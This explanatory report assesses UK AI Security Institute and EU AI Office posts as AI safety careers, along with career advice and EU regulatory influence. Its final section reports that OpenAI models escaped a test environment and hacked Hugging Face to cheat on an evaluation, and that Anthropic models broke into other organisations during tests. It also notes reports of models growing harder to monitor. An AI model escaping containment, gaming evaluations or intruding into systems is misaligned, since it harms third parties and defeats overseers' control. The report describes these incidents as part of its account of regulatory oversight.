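# The impact of UK and EU government jobs as careers in AI safety

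## What are these jobs, and what would make one of them high-impact?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, whether because someone misuses a system or because it behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. In Europe, the civil servants who deal with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) work mostly in London, where a British government institute tests these models, and in Brussels, where the European Commission enforces the EU's law on them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the firms that build most of these models are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Someone who wants to make AI less dangerous, and could do so at an AI company, a nonprofit or in the American government, therefore has reason to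 ask what a European official can change.

### The posts in London

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers and engineers write tests, run them on new models and study the results. They test, for example, how much a model helps with a cyberattack, how easily a user can get round its safeguards, and whether it could copy itself and evade human control. AISI does much of this before a developer releases the model, which is known as pre-deployment testing. The institute's policy staff pass the findings on to ministers and allied governments.

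All of it depends on the companies' consent. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also state that "AISI is not a regulator".

AISI used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose policy teams also wrote the government's AI policy. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI and responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, while online safety and science went elsewhere. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had not been assigned to another department, as Koopman (2026) reported in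 *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

A policy official in the Cabinet Office writes advice for the AI minister, consults companies and other departments, and drafts proposals for new laws. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives a fair picture of one month's work: a plan for serious incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and a search for ways to report near misses. These officials cannot give orders to an AI company either, but they can help write the law that would allow someone to do so. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. When the MPs reported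 a month later, Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

The team closest to the Prime Minister is the AI Taskforce, a new part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its head is Ollie Ilott, a director general, which is one grade below the top of the civil service (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). The Taskforce is responsible for driving the government's overall AI strategy, including growth and public services, so safety is only part of its work. Its staff have no legal power over companies, but they can influence policy through the Prime Minister, who can direct every department at once. The Prime Minister also has a personal adviser on AI. Jade Leung held that post until the end of September 2026 while also serving as AISI's chief technology officer, and was then due to advise the Taskforce on security (Cabinet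 Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The system is small enough that one person can take a test result directly from the laboratory to the Prime Minister's office.

### The posts in Brussels and the national capitals

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission published the decision that founded it in February 2024. Much of the office has little to do with catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including one that promotes robotics and another that promotes AI in health. Many of the lawyers work in the unit for regulation and compliance, where they prepare guidance on what the Act requires and help investigate possible breaches.

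The Safety Unit, officially named "AI Safety", handles severe risks from the most capable models. It has more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to an answer from the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the number at 36 in July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, the unit's technology specialists ask companies for information, analyse the risks of their models, and work with lawyers in mixed teams when a company may have broken the law. The risks they look for include help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

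Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents and access to models, and to fine companies that do not comply. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

It is also hiring. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) invited applications for about 40 posts during 2027, mostly in the Safety Unit and the regulation unit. The posts are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Successful applicants will be contract agents with fixed-term contracts, unlike the permanent officials whom the EU recruits by competition.

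Elsewhere in the Commission, many officials work on AI but few work on frontier safety. The European Commission's *Policy Officer in DG RTD* (2026), for example, advertises a post in the research department's unit for AI in science and critical technologies. A policy officer in such a unit prepares programmes, briefings and consultations. The officer may have some say over research funding, but has no authority over the companies that build frontier models.

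In the European Parliament, members' assistants and the advisers of the political groups draft amendments, letters and written questions. Parliament makes law jointly with the national governments. It cannot order a company to give access to a model, but it can press the Commission. Virkkunen provided her staffing figures because a Polish member, Piotr Müller, had asked for them. In May 2026, five members from different groups wrote to complain that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks.

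National ministries negotiate EU laws on behalf of their governments, send representatives to the board that advises on how to apply the AI Act, and set up the authorities that enforce its rules for high-risk uses of AI. Those authorities can compel companies within their remit, but that remit does not cover the frontier models themselves. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national body would be the single point of contact, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

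### How people judge impact

"High-impact" has a fairly definite meaning in this debate, taken from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their time and money can do the most good. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job listing, carried a Safety Unit vacancy with two "routes to impact": direct impact on an important cause, and career capital. A careful candidate would split direct impact into four parts, making five things to estimate in all.

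The impact of one of these jobs depends first on how much the institution can change. A road-safety agency that can take a dangerous car off the market has more reach than one that can only publish crash-test scores, but the gap narrows if drivers and manufacturers study the scores closely. The same caution applies to comparing the AI Office with AISI. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) presented the power to compel as an advantage over the British and American institutes. It is a formal advantage, but a regulator may leave a power unused, and a company may act on a warning that it was free to ignore.

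*Discretion* is the room an official has to decide something without a minister, a commissioner or a superior deciding it. For example, an evaluator may have discretion over which dangerous ability to test first in a new model, but not over publishing the result, which needs the director's approval. Reach and discretion roughly multiply, so a junior official who decides nothing has almost no influence of her own, even in a powerful institution.

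*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened if the next-best candidate had taken it. Suppose Anna would find ten serious flaws a year as a government tester, and Ben, the runner-up, would find eight. Anna's counterfactual impact is two flaws a year. If there were no acceptable runner-up and the post stayed empty, her impact would be all ten.

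Anna's impact also depends on what she would have done otherwise. Suppose she would have found five flaws that year at a nonprofit, and Ben would design advertisements if he didn't get the post. Then testers find ten flaws if she takes the job and thirteen if she declines it (her five plus Ben's eight). Her accepting leaves the world worse off, even though she is the better tester. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence, but the example shows why winning a competitive post is weak evidence of having made a difference.

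*Personal fit* is how well someone's abilities and temperament suit the work. A brilliant programmer who can't stand waiting three weeks for four people to approve a two-page note will probably do badly in a ministry, and may well leave. Fit affects the comparison with the runner-up because it determines whether Anna finds ten flaws or six.

The last factor is *career capital*, the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make a person more useful in later jobs. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist nonprofit that gives career advice, also includes experience and judgement. A lawyer who spends three years reading companies' safety documents for the Commission learns what a weak one looks like. She can use that knowledge later at a court, a think tank or an AI company, even if none of her decisions ever changed a model.

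The impact of any of these jobs can also be negative. An official who promotes a badly designed test may persuade a minister that a dangerous model is safe, and an official with more influence does more harm this way. 80,000 Hours warns people in this field to take great care not to worsen the threats they are trying to reduce.

### Why the answer differs from person to person

For a machine-learning researcher, a post at the AI Security Institute (AISI) or in the Safety Unit resembles jobs outside government. AISI offers technical applicants pre-release access to several frontier models and the freedom to publish, and it can hire people of almost any nationality for these roles. The impact of taking such a post is hard to estimate because it depends on what would happen otherwise. Researchers with these skills can often join a company's safety team instead, so they may give up a lot by working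 in government. But government pays them less than industry, which could reduce the number of applicants, so the next-best candidate might be much weaker, or there might be none. The first effect lowers the impact of taking the post and the second raises it, and which is larger depends on the individual.

Legal skill matters more in the AI Office than in AISI, which has no statute to enforce. It is part of the AI Office's core work because the Commission must be able to defend a fine or an order in court. Brussels already has plenty of competent regulatory lawyers, which suggests that one more would have little counterfactual impact. The rare lawyer who can also follow an argument about whether a safety test measured the right thing would have more. If the UK Parliament gives the government power to inspect AI companies, British posts will begin to need such lawyers too.

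A policy generalist, someone who writes clearly, learns a subject quickly and knows how government works, can apply almost anywhere on the list, including the Cabinet Office, the Taskforce, a Commission unit or a member's office in the Parliament. Many other people can do the same, so whoever would be hired instead would probably also do the job well. But generalists often work closer to ministers than technical staff do, and a well-timed paragraph of advice can matter more than a year of testing. Nationality also limits their options, since AISI's non-technical posts are open only to people who meet the civil service nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status.

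Beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive change the estimate of a job's impact as much as profession does. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Someone who expects it within two years should give career capital almost no weight, because there will be little time to use it. For that person, a job's impact depends on what it allows in the first months, and so on which models the institution can already examine, which powers it already holds, and how soon a newcomer is allowed to make decisions. The starting date matters too, since on that view a contract agent who arrives in Brussels in the autumn of 2027 would have about a year left.

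For someone with fifteen years to work in, a junior post with no discretion can be a sensible start. In about 2023, 80,000 Hours distinguished three routes through government: climbing the ranks, becoming a specialist who moves in and out, and taking a post for its immediate effect. It did not generally recommend planning a career around immediate effect. That advice depends on having time for the other two routes, which a person with a two-year horizon does not have. An institution's current powers are also a poorer guide to a job's impact over fifteen years, since AISI could gain legal authority in that time and the AI Office could lose some of its own.

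Most people are uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who thinks two years and fifteen years are equally likely might count career capital at about half its full value. They would then prefer a job that offers some immediate impact, such as testing a model this year, along with skills that will still be useful in 2040.

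## What have career advisers said about them?

Most published advice on these careers comes from effective altruists, much of it in posts on the movement's online forum. The advisers agree that a few government jobs in Europe can matter a great deal, but they disagree about how those jobs compare with ones in Washington. None of them has followed officials over time to see what they achieved.

### The British civil service

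The fullest assessment of British government jobs is 80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs*, which covers the civil service as a whole. It predates AISI by several years, so it describes hiring for Brexit and suggests a graduate scheme at the Department for International Development, which closed in 2020.

80,000 Hours interviewed eight civil servants for its advice on UK government careers. Three worked at the Treasury, and five were on the Fast Stream, a graduate scheme that prepares recruits for senior posts. It also spoke to a senior political adviser, an experienced official who had moved to a think tank, and the development economist Owen Barder, and read several books on how British government works. It describes none of these people as working on AI.

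It concluded that the civil service can be among the highest-impact options for someone who meets three conditions:

- They fit the work well enough to have a good chance of reaching an influential role.
- They can work on policy that bears on one of the world's most pressing problems.
- They have a clear "edge" over a typical civil servant, such as specialist knowledge or more concern for the long-term future.

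80,000 Hours thinks someone who meets all three will probably do more good in government than by "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate to effective charities. The comparison made sense because 80,000 Hours was known for recommending earning to give, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between offers from AISI and an AI company's safety team.

The conditions are still a useful checklist, but they apply differently at AISI. Almost anyone who gets a research post there meets the second condition. The third is probably harder to meet than in an ordinary department. A civil servant in a transport team may be the only person there who worries about catastrophic risk, but at AISI she would compete with many applicants who share that worry and know the subject well.

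Some of the detailed advice is now out of date. For work on AI risk, 80,000 Hours suggested the Government Office for Science and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, but the government later put AISI in neither. 80,000 Hours also recommended the Cabinet Office, for its work on national security and catastrophes, and AISI moved there in 2026. The review advised readers to avoid analytical specialisms such as statistics, arguing that generalists usually decide the main parts of a policy, and it suggested academia or a think tank for people with one outstanding skill. AISI hires people for such skills, so a machine-learning researcher who followed the review closely today might rule out the British government job that suits her best.

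Many civil servants told 80,000 Hours that they didn't feel they had much influence. The organisation replied that influence in government is like voting, in that one person's contribution usually changes nothing but occasionally tips a large decision. That may well be right, but it means an official who has seen no effect after five years can't tell whether she has been unlucky or is in the wrong job.

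A British civil servant reached a more confident conclusion in *Ideological tensions as an Effective Altruist in the civil service* (2022). The author had spent four years in government, including at the Home Office, the Cabinet Office and the Alan Turing Institute, and was then a technical lead on policy for law and AI. The essay compares being a minister or civil servant with working in a research centre, university, company or charity. It argues that ministers decide, civil servants recommend and then carry out the decision, and everyone else advises, so it ranks ministers first, civil servants second and advisers third. Ministers often do what their officials recommend. The author was also struck that policy leads with one or two years' experience chose which comments to use from professors with twenty. Since hardly anyone can become a minister, the author thought that one more person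 would probably do more good in government than elsewhere.

That argument holds only for people who want to change government policy. The comparison leaves out researchers who influence AI without going through a minister, for example by persuading a developer to delay a release or finding a safer way to train a model. The essay also acknowledges what civil servants give up. Ministers can decide against the evidence, and an official who objects can carry out the policy anyway, obstruct it or resign, all of which the author found unsatisfactory.

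### The American comparison

80,000 Hours ranks American government work above its European equivalents. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* (2023) cites the global influence of the United States and its jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. It presents posts elsewhere as options for people who can't or don't want to work in American policy. 80,000 Hours did not generally expect these posts to have as much impact, but thought they could complement the work in Washington. Britain, which had just announced the taskforce that became AISI, might encourage American officials by showing that regulation can work. The EU's data protection law had already changed how companies behaved outside Europe, and its AI law might do the same. This is the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies apply them worldwide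 or other governments copy them.

80,000 Hours' newer pages contain even less about Europe. *AI policy in the US government* describes the federal government as likely to be the world's most consequential AI regulator, and does not assess any British or EU post. *AI policy and strategy research* lists three government bodies with research roles, all American. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for national security risks. AISI does similar work but is not listed.

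This looks more like inattention than a negative verdict, because 80,000 Hours also advertises the jobs. Its job board page *UK Government, AI Security Institute* listed six openings and linked to general articles about AI risk and technical policy work. Its *UK Government* page listed ten openings and linked to the old civil service review. 80,000 Hours has updated its American advice much more. It published *Working in US AI policy* in 2019, revised it in 2023 and directed readers to a replacement in November 2025. The only dated update in the British review is a 2022 note that the Fast Stream would pause for a year.

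The advice for the two countries also conflicts on where to start. 80,000 Hours usually recommends a graduate scheme to recent graduates in Britain, but generally advises against a low-level civil service job in the United States as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. Some of the difference arises because Washington has more openings than London for outsiders to become political appointees or work for a legislator. But promotion is slow in London too, so a reader who expects transformative AI within a few years should probably take the American warning seriously there as well.

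### Brussels, from 2019 to 2026

Advice about the EU has changed more. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, says on its page *European AI policy careers* that it does not yet have expertise on the subject, and refers readers to a 2019 guide by Lauro Langosco and a post from 2020.

Langosco had no experience in the field and compiled the guide from conversations with people in EU and national institutions. He leaned towards starting in a national government, since officials moved from there to Brussels more easily than the other way, and a Commission official could spend years stuck on an unrelated subject. He was fairly uncertain about this, and thought the EU might be the most powerful institution open to someone from a small country.

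*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* is an anonymous post from 2020. Its author had been thinking about such careers for about a year, had attended a workshop and talked to people in the field, and described much of the analysis as "fairly superficial". The post ranks careers in American national security policy above careers in British technology policy and European foreign policy and, less confidently, above work on EU regulation. The author found it hard to believe that a foreign government could have more influence over American developers than the US government. But if hundreds of effective altruists went to Washington and very few to European capitals, the next person might do more good in Europe.

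The author also expected the EU to pass its AI law soon and then make only less decisive choices about AI for the next ten or twenty years. That now looks mistaken, because much of what the AI Act means for frontier models depended on work done after it came into force in August 2024. The Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the Act, followed in July 2025 with detailed safety and security requirements.

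In 2022, before the EU AI Act passed, *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* collected arguments on both sides. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) It concluded that the EU was relevant on balance, but it deliberately did not weigh the arguments against each other, and it disagreed with three of them. One argument in favour was that people gain credibility by being present when officials make early decisions, and can use it later when the decisions matter more. One argument against was that EU legislation might come too late if AGI was less than about five years away. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, more than four years after the post, so the worry about delay was reasonable.

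A related post, *Argument against impact*, set out the objection that the EU does not lead in AI development. One commenter agreed that the EU shouldn't be the priority but thought it worth experimenting to see how much influence was possible. Another thought EU work might not have the most impact in itself but could prepare people for more important jobs in the United States or China. The same commenter had the impression that Brussels had more entry-level jobs in AI policy.

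*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* points out that contacts and policy knowledge gained in one capital are much less useful in another, and that most US federal jobs require citizenship. This weakens the argument for taking a government job as training. A French lawyer who spends three years at the Commission learns a lot about EU law but still can't apply for most jobs at the US Department of Commerce. Her experience would help her more at a think tank or an AI company.

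By February 2024 attention had moved from writing the law to enforcing it. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024) called the AI Office "overall the largest opportunity for impact". Its anonymous author, who feared that openly discussing career strategy could damage their reputation, claimed long experience and a strong network in EU AI policy, and had given career advice to dozens of people. The author favoured the AI Office largely because of timing. It planned to hire about 100 people, roughly 80 from outside the department that housed it, and early recruits could help direct its resources towards the largest companies and the most severe risks.

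"Largest" here meant largest compared with other ways to influence EU policy, such as think tanks, national authorities and standards bodies. The post did not compare the AI Office with AISI, an AI company or Washington. It was also a forecast, because the Commission was only just setting up the office, which had no track record.

### The case from importance, tractability and neglectedness

The most developed argument for EU work is *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a February 2026 post by a few current and former Commission staff, all effective altruists ("EAs"). It uses a framework that effective altruists often apply to causes: how large the problem is, how far extra work can change it, and how few people already work on it. The post covers animal welfare, global health and pandemics as well as AI.

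The officials argue that the EU is important because it can make binding law for 450 million people. They describe the AI Act as the only comprehensive AI law in any major jurisdiction, and note that the AI Office plays a key part in drawing up the rules it enforces. These points establish that the EU has authority, but the post contains little about how much companies change in response.

They base their argument for tractability on what they have seen at work. Politics limits what officials can do about controversial questions, but they often have a say over technical ones, such as which evaluations AI companies must run. The officials nevertheless think that most Commission jobs have fairly low impact and a small number have a great deal. A job's impact depends mainly on its unit (the smallest division of the Commission), which outsiders find hard to judge. The first unit also tends to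 shape which jobs a person gets later. The recommendation is much narrower than the title suggests, because the argument implies turning down most of the jobs.

The officials guess that about two dozen people across the EU institutions are effective altruists or close to the movement. The Commission alone has about 32,000 staff. They argue that a newcomer's impact is therefore often "entirely counterfactual", because whoever would otherwise have got the job would probably have had very different values.

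This is the weakest part of the case when applied to AI safety. The officials think most of the fields they discuss have only one or two such people, and they know of none in global health. If the total is close to two dozen, most of the others must work on AI or in fields the post doesn't cover. The Safety Unit also recruits openly for work on severe AI risks, and effective altruists advertise its vacancies to each other. The runner-up for a job there may therefore care about the same risks, which is much less likely in a unit that distributes development aid.

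One commenter on the post, who had experience of the Commission, questioned whether so few staff had the right outlook, since the health and environment departments had for decades employed many idealistic people who might never have heard of effective altruism. Another agreed with much of the post but thought that, except for clearly defined openings such as the AI Office's contract posts, most people might have reasonable alternatives to the EU. The second comment seems about right for AI safety. It supports applying to the Safety Unit, but gives little reason to take just any Commission job in the hope of moving there.

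### How far to trust the advice

The advisers' views changed a lot between 2019 and 2026, mostly because the institutions did. Early advice treated Brussels as a place where a law was about to be written, and later advice treated it as a place to enforce one. British advice began with general policy jobs, while current listings include specialist posts at AISI. These institutional changes were good reasons to revise the advice, but the revisions weren't based on new evidence about people's careers, and the recent advice is no better tested than the old.

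The sources also draw on each other. Langosco adapted an 80,000 Hours guide to American careers, the 2020 post referred readers to Langosco and to 80,000 Hours, and BlueDot Impact refers readers to both posts. Nearly all the writers belong to the same movement and use the same vocabulary, and some are probably friends. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

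Most of them also had some stake in the answer. Officials who find the work pointless tend to leave, and few of them write forum posts about it, although the 2026 group did include former staff. That group was also promoting a recruitment competition that opened the same month. Employers make stronger claims, as expected in recruitment material. The AI Security Institute's 2026 vacancy notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls the institute "the best place to shape both AI development and government action".

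Job boards add little. Effective Altruism's board gave the same two labels, direct impact and career capital, to the Safety Unit vacancy and to an AISI post for a strategy and delivery adviser, who coordinates approvals and timelines. Both jobs may deserve these labels, but labels this broad can't help a candidate choose between them.

Career advisers disagree on some questions that matter to candidates, including whether senior officials have more influence. 80,000 Hours expects influence to rise with seniority, other things being equal. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, reports surprisingly little connection between seniority and influence. They could both be right, since the Commission and the British civil service are different organisations, but neither claim is based on a count of which officials made which decisions.

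Nobody appears to have published a survey or follow-up study that would settle these questions. The closest evidence is placement news from training programmes. GovAI, a research nonprofit that also trains people for careers in AI governance, had 74 participants in its three-month fellowship in 2025, and names AISI, Google DeepMind and the US Senate among the places its alumni went that year. The list doesn't show how many went to each or what they did after arriving. The officials who wrote the 2026 post estimate that perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of Commission trainees in each intake stay on, but this too is a guess, and it covers all subjects.

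A better test would be to spend several years following people who narrowly won posts at AISI or the AI Office and people who narrowly missed them. Researchers could ask both groups, and their colleagues, which decisions they changed and what they would otherwise have done. The numbers would be small and the answers partly subjective, but candidates would learn more about counterfactual impact from a study of thirty people in each group than from another round of interviews with serving officials.

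## Do EU rules change what frontier AI companies do worldwide?

The case for working in Brussels rests partly on the Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012. An official who helps enforce an EU rule has some influence over American AI companies, and far more if they follow the rule in every country.

### How a European rule spreads

The first form of the effect, which scholars call *de facto*, requires no action by foreign governments. A company that sells in Europe can follow a new EU rule everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or leave, and it picks the cheapest option. Suppose the company makes €100 million a year in the EU, which it would lose by leaving. Following the rule worldwide would cost €30 million. Following it only in Europe would cost €50 million, made up of €10 million to comply and €40 million to maintain two versions of the product.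 The company would therefore follow the rule worldwide. If maintaining the second version cost only €5 million, the company would follow the rule only in Europe, and its product in America would not change.

Bradford gives five conditions for companies to follow an EU rule worldwide. The EU market must be large enough that leaving it would hurt the company. The rule must be stricter than the rules elsewhere, or it would not change what companies do outside the EU. Regulators must have the expertise and staff to catch violations, or companies can ignore the rule. The rule must apply to something that can't easily move, such as sales to European consumers. A tax on AI laboratories in Paris would not meet this condition, because the laboratories could move to London. Finally, serving Europe separately must cost more than following the rule everywhere.

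For frontier AI, whether the last condition holds depends on what the rule covers. A company won't pay for a second training run just for Europe, so a rule about training would probably change what it does worldwide. A security rule probably would too, because protecting the model only on European servers would leave the same model open to theft elsewhere. A rule about release need not have this effect, since the company can delay a product in Europe by a month, or switch off one feature there, at little cost.

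In the second form, called *de jure*, other governments pass similar laws. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, 2022) describes several ways this can happen. A government may copy an EU law because it looks like a good model, or because the EU promotes it in international bodies. Companies that already follow the EU rule may lobby for it at home so that their rivals bear the same cost. The EU can also offer benefits, such as easier data transfers, to countries with equivalent rules. Most of these routes require foreign legislators who want to regulate and think the European law is working.

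### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about the Commission's draft of the AI Act a few months before ChatGPT came out. They tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the draft. They thought the *de facto* form particularly likely for large American technology companies selling systems in the Act's "high-risk" category, which includes hiring software and AI in medical devices. They also expected the Act to matter as the first detailed legal account of what trustworthy AI means.

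Nobody can check that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 reports. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that legislators first meant to regulate only applications of AI, and decided to cover the underlying models, including frontier models, after ChatGPT's launch. The frontier companies' behaviour is therefore a test of the paper's reasoning more than of its predictions.

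### What the companies have to do

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) links these further duties to risks such as chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The law presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

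The Code of Practice turns those general duties into procedures. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework explaining how it will judge and limit severe risks, and to give the AI Office a report on each new model. It also agrees to use outside evaluators in many cases and to meet deadlines for reporting incidents (five days for a serious cybersecurity breach). Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

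### Have companies changed?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Most of the leading Western developers therefore signed, which is a good result for a voluntary document.

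Signing the Code is weaker evidence of changed behaviour than it looks, because several signatories already did much of what it requires. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the AI Act entered into force. The Code did make these existing practices harder to drop, which has some value when companies are racing each other.

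Company policies on harmful manipulation are a better test of whether EU rules have an effect. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its framework. The Code, published that July, included harmful manipulation among the risks signatories must assess. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, which applies to its models everywhere. The timing fits a Brussels effect, but Google DeepMind presented the change as a product of its own research, so the Code may not have influenced it.

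However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many companies have published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none. The EU has required these summaries for new models since August 2025, and the requirement is easy to meet. If companies neglect it in Europe, they have no compliant practice to extend to other countries.

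The Code also leaves companies a lot of discretion. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code names the steps at which a company must disclose something but lets the company decide what is relevant. Her best example is OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disclosed that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and that it had released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The decision may have been reasonable, but a company can evidently report a worsening safety problem and then go ahead on its own judgement.

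Some companies have withheld products from Europe. Meta said in 2024 that it would keep its models that handle both images and text out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025 and blamed EU competition law. Both cases show that companies can treat Europe separately when they release products, though neither was mainly about the AI Act's rules for frontier models. Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models will now reach the EU a few weeks later than other markets while companies finish their compliance work. Such a delay would not stop someone in another country from using a model to help build a weapon.

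### Have other governments copied the law?

The laws most similar to the EU's frontier rules are American. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York followed in December. Both laws strongly resemble the Code, but the states could have taken the idea from the companies' own frameworks, as the EU largely did. California's law also differs from the EU's rules in ways that suggest it was not simply copied from them. Its threshold, 10²⁶ calculations, is ten times higher, and it requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

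South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, looks more like the EU's. It sets special duties for "high-impact" uses and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly €18,000), which is negligible for a frontier company. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI and has no penalties for companies. The EU seems to have influenced the structure of Asian AI laws more than their strength.

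The AI Act also lacks the reputation that would make it an attractive model. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that a law once praised as a blueprint had become a cautionary tale because of delays, a shortage of staff and money, and worries about competitiveness. Diplomacy looks a little more promising. Uuk also reports that the EU supports a Finnish and Norwegian plan, with 20 further signatories, to create an international body to monitor AI safety. But the American government opposes international regulation, and without its support such a body would have little access to the companies that matter most.

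### The Commission's powers and their first use

Until August 2026, the Commission could do little to a company that ignored its legal duties. It now has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Part of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and other information | Requests since 24 August |
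| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it, using its own staff or outside experts | None |
| Article 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce a serious risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Article 101 | Fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission normally follows this list in order. It can evaluate a model if the documents don't show whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a severe risk, for instance after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It can order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

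Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. According to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, the Commission can also interview company staff during investigations.

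The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the office very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of the most advanced models also got questions about their Article 55 duties. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. She would not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

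These are sensible questions, and having to answer one it had never thought about might lead a company to improve its practice. But a request for information does not require the company to change anything.

The next requests were about specific incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on the evaluation, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), retelling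 a Euronews article, adds that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

In November the Commission was still asking the companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

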